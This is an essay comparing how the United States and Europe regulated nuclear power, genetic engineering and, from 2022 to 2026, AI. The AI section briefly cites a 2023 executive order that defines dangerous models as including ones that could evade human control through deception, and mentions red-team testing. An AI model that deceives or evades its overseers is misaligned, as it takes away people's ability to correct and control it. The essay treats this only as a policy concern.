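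They measured nuclear power's image by counting magazine articles listed by subject in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American magazines. Coders sorted the titles on civilian nuclear power into positive, negative and neutral, roughly by whether an industry executive would be pleased to see them. To track the venue, they used a published index of congressional hearings, noting which committee held each hearing and whether it dealt with promoting the industry or with complaints about it. They also collected data on regulations, interest groups and share prices.

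In the 1950s, favorable article titles far outnumbered critical ones. Critical titles overtook them around the end of the 1960s, and favorable titles never regained their majority. Coverage grew as it became more critical, so the public was reading more about nuclear power and liking it less. Hearings followed a similar course. The Joint Committee had held nearly all of them, mostly on how to develop the technology. During the 1970s, the number of hearings rose steeply, other committees held a growing share, and most came to focus on critical topics.

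The counts are good evidence about timing, because Baumgartner and Jones used the same index and coding rule across decades of articles. They are weaker evidence about causes, because a title is a crude guide to an article and journalists may have turned critical in response to real trouble at the plants. *Point Predictions and the Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, a later study by other researchers, supports the theory with a different measure, linking sharp changes in federal nuclear budgets to the attention of Congress and the president.

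### How the AEC lost control

A surge in reactor orders strained the AEC's licensing process in the late 1960s. In 1963 General Electric had offered to build a complete plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to start a market. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them several times the size of anything then running. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its caseload by about 600 percent. The average review of a construction permit lengthened from a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition".

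Larger reactors raised a new danger. The AEC had relied on the containment, the thick building around a reactor, to hold whatever escaped in an accident. The safety committee warned in 1966 that the fuel in a large reactor might melt through the floor if the cooling failed, and an AEC task force agreed the next year that the containment might not hold. Preventing a major release therefore depended on the emergency cooling system. When researchers in Idaho tested a small model of one in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed considerably from a real reactor, but the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. The results became public anyway, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts.

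Opponents also challenged the AEC through state governments and the courts. In 1969 Minnesota ordered a new plant to release no more than about 3 percent of the radioactivity that the AEC allowed. The courts later ruled that only the federal government could set such limits. But in June 1971 the AEC itself proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests. The next month a federal appeals court ruled for environmental groups in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, holding that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act."

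The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, declined to appeal and told the industry not to expect the agency to fight its political battles. Hearings on emergency cooling ran for 135 days and damaged the AEC's credibility further. By 1974 critics wanted to separate promotion from regulation, and President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that would license plants faster. Congress abolished the AEC that year and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977.

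This sequence fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, except that the first serious warnings about large reactors came from the AEC's own experts, on an advisory committee that Congress had strengthened in 1957. Outsiders then spread those doubts.

### What Three Mile Island changed

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. About 144,000 people left the area. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that could be blamed on the accident.

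The Three Mile Island accident was a focusing event in Birkland's sense, but it came too late to explain the main changes in the industry's fortunes. Utilities had ordered close to 40 reactors a year in 1973 and 1974, according to *Turning the tide of public opinion on nuclear power*, and officials forecast that 1,000 would be running by 2000. Orders fell to about four a year from 1975 and stopped after 1978. By the time of the accident, the AEC had been gone for more than four years and the Joint Committee for nearly two. Hultman and Koomey found that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (Koomey, 2013) concludes that it was not.

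*Nuclear Power in America after Three Mile Island* (1979), an assessment written 16 days after the accident, found the industry's future already in doubt, mainly because of lower demand forecasts, longer construction times and rising costs. Demand matters most here because neither protesters nor regulators controlled it. According to the National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992), peak electricity use was forecast in 1974 to grow 7.6 percent a year for a decade, but it grew 2.9 percent a year. A utility would need to double its capacity in ten years at the forecast rate, but add only about a third at the actual rate.

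Nuclear power's costs are hard to separate from public opposition to it. Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation had a major effect on licensing and costs. Regulators could not settle what level of risk was acceptable, so the same arguments returned in case after case. Some of the industry's economic trouble before 1979 was therefore also political, but it did not result from an accident.

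An earlier accident, in October 1966, had changed very little. Part of the fuel melted in the Detroit Edison breeder reactor, which the safety committee had doubted, but few people outside the industry noticed, and the boom peaked the following year. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the public was already suspicious and organized critics were ready to interpret the news. France, where a state-owned company built the plants and opponents had fewer opportunities to intervene, kept building after Three Mile Island and canceled only two plants.

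After the Three Mile Island accident, a poll found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than supported it. The NRC issued no full-power license until August 1980, then tightened operator training and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. It also required an evacuation plan for everyone within ten miles, which gave states a way to obstruct plants. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the finished plant, which had cost more than $5 billion, never sold power commercially. An alarmed public did win new safety rules, as *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* describes, but the NRC still licensed more than 40 reactors in the nine years after the pause.

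### Licensing reform and the demand from data centers

In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. The first opened 11 years after it was licensed, so the licensing process explains only part of the delay.

Congress nevertheless concentrated on licensing. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024 after the Senate passed it by 88 votes to 2, cut the fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for reviews and set faster schedules for some plants at existing nuclear sites. It also told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. This brought a small element of promotion back into regulation, 50 years after Congress had separated the two.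 That same year, Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act for 40 years.

President Trump went much further in an executive order of May 23, 2025. He accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm of having too little nuclear power. He told it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026. In a separate order that day, he told the Energy Department to approve test reactors itself, aiming to have at least three operating by July 4, 2026. The next month he dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

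The NRC proposed a 553-page licensing overhaul in the summer of 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) and a further package on September 11. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* said the agency was carrying out an order to "refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development". The first major change to its reactor rules under the order became final only on October 22. Companies can now support a commercial application with test results from reactors approved by the Energy Department or the Department of War, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial plant differs from the test reactor. The government still controls permission and requires proof, but a developer can now gather much of its evidence under a department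 whose job is to promote the technology.

Data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services, have made new reactors easier to finance. They used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, and government researchers expect them to use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Google and Amazon signed deals with developers of small reactors the following month. Data centers do not explain the start of the reform, because the ADVANCE Act was already law before these deals, and its sponsors had introduced it in 2023 with arguments about clean energy and competition with Russia and China. They matter more to the second stage, because Trump's order named AI among the industries that nuclear power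 should supply. Slow growth in electricity demand did most to stop reactor orders in the 1970s. Rising demand removes that problem but does not lower construction costs.

On November 12, 2026, the NRC announced that it would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, both defended the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Nieh argued that it would put the experts where they are most useful. A fast breeder like Detroit's would presumably still qualify for review. But the committee's 1966 warning concerned larger versions of a familiar design, and whether reviewers would catch a similar problem now depends on who decides that it is significant.

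## Genetic engineering in the United States and Europe

The biologists who practiced genetic engineering were the first to demand limits on it, whereas Congress put nuclear power under government control because legislators feared what other countries might do with it. In July 1974 eleven biologists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments, although no experiment had hurt anyone. Within two years American researchers were working under detailed federal rules. By 2000, however, the United States was the more permissive side in a dispute with Europe. American farmers planted genetically modified varieties on about half of their soybean land, while European governments refused to approve any new modified crop.

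### How researchers move genes

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell usually uses as instructions for making a protein. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at particular points with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria make. Some of these enzymes leave "sticky" ends that let researchers join DNA from two species. The product is called recombinant DNA. Bacteria that take it in copy it as they multiply, and they may also make the protein that the added gene encodes. Drug companies produce human insulin this way.

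Plant scientists often modify crops with Agrobacterium, a soil microbe that naturally inserts some of its own DNA into plants. They replace the part of that DNA that causes disease with a gene they want, let the microbe infect plant cells, and grow whole plants from those cells. Most modified crops survive a weedkiller that destroys the weeds around them, make a bacterial protein that poisons certain insects, or both.

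### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned him to object. Laboratories commonly grew DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared the bacteria could spread tumor genes. Berg postponed the experiment because he could not be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

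Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, which made the bacteria resistant. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to write guidelines.

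Researchers everywhere observed the pause, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to end it. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting from tapes and interviews. Berg chose the final participants. The activist group Science for the People argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

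On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how courts might hold scientists liable for injuries and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the rules themselves. The next day they approved a provisional statement by a show of hands, with four or five opposed. The opponents included James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted the pause to end without categorical restrictions.

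The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) allowed most work to resume if precautions matched the estimated risk. Researchers would use physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Precautions would be strict at first and change as scientists learned more. Work with the most dangerous microbes and toxin genes would be postponed.

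### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge dispute

The NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on leaving (P4), and three levels of biological containment. The stance was controlling, since researchers needed the agency's approval even to change a project already under way, but the guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own grants, and most companies complied voluntarily (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director since 1975, wanted guidelines rather than regulations because he could revise them more easily.

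On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a laboratory for this work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Cambridge Day (2026) links the alarm to distrust left by Watergate and by the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Robert Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls that people took the scientists' pause as an admission that the work was dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* likewise describes scientists who left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public when they had frightened it.

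In July the Cambridge council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month halt to experiments at the two highest containment levels (Science for the People's *Current Opinion*) and later extended it. It also appointed a review board of seven residents, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. The residents were frightened at first, but after meeting twice a week for four months and hearing testimony, they agreed unanimously that the research should continue under the existing NIH rules with some additions. Vellucci proposed a complete ban in February 1977 and lost (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The council then adopted the board's plan unanimously. Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws.

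### Why Congress passed no law

Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate genetic engineering research. Federal agencies had concluded that only a statute could bring every private laboratory under the guidelines, and the Carter administration's first proposal did little more than extend the guidelines to those laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy's revised version would have created a commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

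Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists paid little attention until February 1977, when the NIH invited their leaders to read passages from the draft laws. The scientists then appealed strongly to Congress. The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard wanted a federal law that would override Cambridge's. Other advocates insisted that cities be allowed to set stricter rules. Committees in both houses approved bills, but none reached a floor vote.

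The science was also changing. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Fredrickson admitted that too few infection specialists had been consulted on the original guidelines. Revised guidelines took effect in January 1979 and exempted many experiments. In July 1981 the NIH exempted nearly all work with K-12, which about 80 percent of studies used. Two biologists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary, but in 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

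The historian Susan Wright is more suspicious of this relaxation. In *Molecular Politics* (1994) she treats biomedical researchers as an "affected industry" that lobbied to defeat the legislation. She argues that the experts at Falmouth and later meetings focused on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and that scientists used the answer to dismiss a wider set of hazards. Her account explains the failure of the bills well, since opposition in Congress grew soon after scientists mobilized. It explains the relaxation of the guidelines less well, because the scientists who wrote them had promised at Asilomar to start strict and relax later, and they had new evidence when they did so. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the research since, although officials in 1978 could not have known that.

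Security officials had almost no part in these decisions. In June 1982 the NIH committee declined to add a ban on using the technique for biological weapons, because a 1972 treaty already prohibited such weapons. Early control came about because credible specialists gave a warning and the NIH could act on it without Congress, by attaching conditions to its grants.

### Product and process

The 1976 guidelines forbade researchers to release modified organisms outdoors. The NIH later began to grant exceptions, and in 1983 it approved a test in which University of California scientists would spray plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in May 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. Companies could not be sure which agency had the power to approve their products.

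In June 1986, President Reagan's White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework rested on the view that genetic engineering was not dangerous in itself, so agencies should judge each product under existing law. The FDA would handle food and drugs, the Department of Agriculture would handle plants that might be pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would handle pesticides and certain microbes. The administration wanted the industry to grow, and by relying on existing laws it avoided a debate in Congress that might have produced a stricter law.

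The companies wanted some regulation. Kurt Eichenwald of *The New York Times* reported in 2001 that Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush late in 1986 to ask for it, believing that approval by federal agencies would reassure customers. The visit came too late to have produced the Framework, but it may have influenced how agencies applied it. Bush toured a Monsanto laboratory the next year and told his hosts, "We're in the dereg business." The agencies also quarreled, and Fredrickson noted that by 1990 the EPA was refusing to attend the committee meant to coordinate them.

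Old statutes also had the odd effect of making oversight depend on how a crop was made. The Department of Agriculture could regulate plant pests, so it reviewed most modified crops because their developers had inserted genes using Agrobacterium, a bacterium that counts as a plant pest. In 2011 it decided it had no authority over a lawn grass that the company Scotts had engineered to survive a weedkiller, because Scotts had used no DNA from a pest. The FDA announced in 1992 that most foods from modified crops would need no special approval, though companies could consult it.

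European officials chose to regulate the process of genetic engineering. Denmark passed a law in 1986 that banned releases of genetically modified organisms without approval. A German parliamentary inquiry recommended a special law the following year, when the Green Party vocally opposed the technology. The European Commission, which drafts European law, feared that separate national rules would split the single market it hoped to complete by the end of 1992. Its environment department led the drafting of the rules on releases, while the departments for industry and research favored something closer to the American approach. Big chemical and food companies formed a joint lobby, the Senior Advisory Group on Biotechnology, only in 1989, after the Commission had published its proposal. National ministers adopted the directive on releases in April 1990, together with another on laboratories and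 factories.

| | United States, 1986 | European Community, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to a review | The kind of product and its intended use | The use of genetic engineering |
| Law | Existing statutes on food, drugs, pesticides and plant pests | A new directive that each country put into national law |
| Who decides on a crop | Up to three federal agencies | One country's authority, then all governments if any of them objects |

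The difference between the American and European policies is best explained by who wrote them. White House officials who wanted to promote the industry wrote the American policy, while environment officials wrote the European one before companies had organized against it. Science cannot explain the difference, because an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which included Americans and Europeans, had concluded in 1986 that there was no scientific basis for special laws on recombinant DNA. Harm cannot explain it either, since modified organisms had injured nobody on either continent. Existing law made the American choice possible, but European countries also had statutes on food and pesticides and decided that these were not enough.

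### Mad cow disease and the European halt

The European directive at first let modified products onto the market. In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato paste made from modified tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less than the ordinary kind, and sold well. That spring the European Union (EU) approved imports of Monsanto's weedkiller-resistant soybeans.

On March 20, 1996, the British health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease. The most likely cause was contact with cattle that had bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Ministers had insisted for years that British beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, had tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of the cameras. The human disease eventually killed 178 people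 in Britain.

The first American shiploads of modified soybeans reached Europe that autumn, mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had campaigns ready. BSE was a focusing event in Thomas Birkland's sense. Although it had nothing to do with genetic engineering, it made the public less willing to believe officials who called a food safe. In January 1997 the Commission made matters worse by approving a modified maize that most member governments had declined to support, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks.

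Retailers then withdrew modified ingredients that governments had left on the market. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed them from its own products in 1998, and the largest British supermarkets and food manufacturers followed in 1999. Even the tomato paste disappeared from the shelves. A few large chains sold most of Britain's groceries and competed on their own brands, so each had good reason to give way to worried customers. They also had little to lose, because the modified soybeans offered shoppers no benefit and the farmers who saved money on weeding were mostly American.

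The EU approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004, though no law ordered the halt. In June 1999 five governments, led by France and Denmark, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labeling and on tracing modified ingredients, and other governments supported a cautious approach. In 2001 the EU replaced its 1990 directive with a stricter one that limited approvals to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops after release. Laws passed in 2003 required labels on any food in which modified material made up more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient.

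The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's halt in approving genetically modified crops. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that six countries had banned approved crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified foods were safe or whether Europe could require approval in advance. The EU had already resumed approvals by then, mainly for imported animal feed, and the ruling did little for European farmers who wanted to plant the crops. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban cultivation without claiming a risk to health or the environment, and 19 of them soon did so in all or part of their territory.

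An American scare in 2000 shows that alarm did not always lead to control. Campaigners found traces of StarLink, a maize approved only for animals, in taco shells. Food companies recalled about 300 products, and federal scientists tested people who had reported allergic reactions but found no evidence that the maize was to blame. The EPA stopped approving crops for animals alone, but the rest of the regulatory system stayed in place. By 2001, American farmers grew modified varieties on most of their soybean land, up from 17 percent in 1997, so tighter rules would have threatened a large, organized group that hardly existed in Europe.

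### Vogel and the politics of risk

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, sees the dispute over genetically engineered crops as part of a larger reversal. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) he compares rules on food, chemicals, air pollution and consumer products. From about 1960 to 1990 the United States usually adopted the stricter rules, and after 1990 Europe usually did. Vogel gives three reasons. European voters became more worried about risks after a series of regulatory failures, of which BSE was the worst, while American voters became less worried. Officials who favored regulation gained influence in Brussels as Republicans in Congress turned against it. European law came to allow precautionary rules when the science was uncertain, whereas American courts and presidents increasingly demanded formal proof that a risk justified the cost of reducing it.

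Vogel's account explains the European halt very well. It is also consistent with the 1970s, when American scientists and the NIH led the world in restricting genetic research. It explains the original split over crops less well, because the Reagan administration chose the permissive policy in 1986, before Vogel's turning point, and Europe adopted its directive six years before the BSE announcement.

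Other scholars doubt that the reversal happened. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Jonathan Wiener and others, drew a random sample of 100 risks from a list of nearly 3,000 and scored how strictly each side had regulated them from 1970 to 2004. It found rough parity, with only a slight shift toward European strictness. Vogel can reply that a count gives a trivial risk the same weight as a major one, and that he was explaining disputes important enough to affect politics. But then his pattern may hold only for conspicuous cases, not for regulation as a whole. This reply also leaves his theory open to the selection problem that Barbara Geddes described.

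### Jasanoff and national culture

*Designs on Nature* (2005), by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, compares how the United States, Britain and Germany decide what counts as reliable knowledge. She calls these national practices "civic epistemologies". Americans expect rival experts to argue in public, often in court, and they trust numbers. The British have relied on experienced people known for their public service, and Germans on committees that represent the main groups in society. The three countries therefore approached genetic engineering differently. American officials asked whether each product was safe, British officials monitored the process used to make it, and Germans debated what kind of program the state should run and wanted a statute to define it.

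Her account explains why BSE did so much damage in Britain, which Vogel's leaves unclear. A system that depends on trusted people suffers badly when those people turn out to be wrong. American regulators who make mistakes face lawsuits and hearings, but citizens never expected to take them at their word.

The objection to Jasanoff's theory is that culture changes slowly, while policy changed quickly. British shoppers bought labeled tomato paste in 1996 and rejected it by 1999. The NIH regulated a process in 1976, and so did Cambridge, although Americans supposedly judge products. It is also hard to test a theory that infers a nation's culture from the same disputes it then explains. Jasanoff could answer that culture influences how people argue and what reassures them but does not determine the result. That version of her theory is more convincing, but it can't predict which stance a government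 will take. Vogel better explains when European policy hardened, while Jasanoff better explains the form that each country's rules and doubts took. But which officials drafted the rules explains the choices of 1986 and 1990 better than either theory does.

### Europe's law on new genomic techniques

The European definition had consequences long after BSE. In the 2010s plant breeders began to use CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen spot without necessarily adding genes from another species. The 2001 directive exempted older methods that caused random mutations with radiation or chemicals, but in July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover the newer, more precise methods. Breeders therefore needed full approval for a small, deliberate change made with CRISPR but not for thousands of random changes made with radiation.

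National governments asked the Commission for a study in 2019, and the Commission proposed a new law in July 2023. Thirty organizations from the European food and farming industry welcomed the law's approval, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). FEFAC's *NGTs Regulation adopted by the European Parliament* describes how the animal-feed industry had pressed members of the Parliament in the preceding months. European industry was far better organized than it had been in 1990. Its arguments about drought, pesticides and dependence on imports also pointed to benefits for European farmers that the first modified soybeans had not offered.

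The Parliament gave its final approval on June 17, 2026. The law covers plants that breeders have changed by targeted mutation or by inserting genes from plants they could have crossed anyway, and it sorts them into two groups:

- Category 1 plants are equivalent to what nature or conventional breeding could produce. Once an authority has verified this, they are exempt from the law on genetically modified organisms, as the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* explains.
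- Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and remain under that law, with some adaptations.

The European Commission describes this as judging plants by their final genetic characteristics and not by how they were produced, which is close to what American officials said in 1986. But breeders must still have a plant's status verified before release, and plants with genes from unrelated species are still covered by the 2001 rules.

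The two sides disagree even about what to call the plants. Britain's environment department, Defra, uses the term "modern precision breeding methods" in its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). Meunier (2026), writing for the French campaign group Inf'OGM, calls them deregulated GMOs that companies will sell without a risk assessment and without labels, except on the seed. His complaint about labels is stronger, because shoppers who want to avoid these plants will be unable to recognize them. His complaint about risk applies equally to conventionally bred plants, which no European authority reviews in this way.

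Much of the remaining argument was over patents, which could let a company control traits that farmers and small breeders had previously been free to use. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) promises safeguards for farmers' access but leaves the plants patentable. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that farm animals and microbes still have no equivalent route.

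The law entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will not apply until July 17, 2028. The European Commission must first write the detailed rules for verifying category 1 plants, and on August 31 it invited the public to submit evidence on them. Until the law applies, a European breeder who edits a single letter of a plant's DNA still needs approval under the 2001 directive.

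## American AI policy, 2022 to March 2026

In late 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes text and answers questions on request. Less than six months later, in May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate to regulate AI. When biologists asked for limits on their own research in 1974, federal officials wrote them within two years, but Congress never passed the law Altman asked for. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous", as Lima-Strong reported in *Transcript* (2025). By then the White House had dropped its rules for AI developers and was describing AI development as a race with China.

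### From civil rights to safety

Before ChatGPT, the Biden administration treated AI mainly as a civil rights problem. Its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, had no legal force and dealt largely with software that might discriminate against job applicants, tenants or patients.

ChatGPT broadened senators' worries about AI. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Lindsey Graham noted that nuclear power plants need a license from a commission and asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed that a new agency was needed and thought only some tools might need licenses. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency.

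The senators treated the internet policy of the 1990s as a mistake. Graham gave the example of a mother who could not sue a social media company after bullying drove her child to suicide, and asked the witnesses whether they wanted to repeat that outcome. Altman said he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. Senator Christopher Coons said Congress could not afford to be as late with AI as it had been with social media.

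Altman explained his support for an agency by saying that OpenAI had always been open about AI's dangers. Under Stigler's theory, he may have wanted to burden smaller rivals, since a license costs them proportionally more than it costs a market leader. But Altman no longer wanted such rules in 2025, when OpenAI had more rivals than in 2023. He may instead have found it easy to support a law that Congress was unlikely to pass soon.

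The White House began by seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. They also agreed to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run a copy of it. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) included no penalty for breaking these commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, as the law firm Akin reported in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023).

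This was the kind of self-regulation that Ira Magaziner had favored for online privacy, but the Biden administration announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would seek a law.

### What Biden's order required

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. Its strictest part covered dual-use foundation models, which the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

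A company developing such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. Until the department settled on a better definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. By public estimates, no model then on sale had reached the 10^26 threshold.

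Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report them as well. A cluster of that size running at full speed would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

Biden's executive order on AI moved the United States only slightly away from a permissive stance. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. The act could plausibly justify collecting information from companies, but a licensing system would have needed a new law. A company therefore had to report bad test results but could still release the model. The order also did not make developers pay for injuries.

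The security explanation fits the order better than the harm explanation. No known disaster had involved the kind of model the order covered. The order named existing harms, such as discrimination and fraud, but dealt with them mostly through guidance and existing law. Its new reporting requirements addressed only dangers that had not yet occurred. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Those rules would have distinguished customers by nationality, as security controls usually do.

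Congress did not turn any of this into law. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee in 2024, said seven AI bills left her committee that year but stalled in the final weeks of the session, and she blamed Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican. Cruz argued at the time that big technology companies and the left were helping the administrative state regulate AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. Podnar (2025), in *Barreling Towards "Significant Misalignment"*, considers polarization and gridlock among the possible reasons the United States has no equivalent of Europe's AI law. Because the reporting duty was not in a statute, the next president could cancel it without Congress.

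### From safety to dominance

The Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order in its July 2024 platform. Donald Trump did so on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Three days later, a second order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In late January, the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. The alarm made the race with China a more persuasive argument, but Trump had already made his decision, and his party had promised the repeal six months earlier.

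Vice President JD Vance delivered the new message at an AI summit in Paris on February 11. He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator's *Read*) and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" (VOA). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

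In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration had set up the institute to test advanced models. Lutnick complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center's framing changed more than its work, and it kept testing models for security risks through voluntary agreements with developers.

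The White House then released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Like the Clinton administration, the Trump administration wanted companies to lead, but it gave different reasons.

| | Clinton's framework, 1997 | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | "a global marketplace" | "promise and peril" | "a race to achieve global dominance" |
| Who should act | "The private sector should lead" | Government, companies, academia and civil society together | "private-sector-led innovation" |
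| Technical standards | The market should set them | A federal agency should write safety guidelines | The same agency should help industries agree on national standards |
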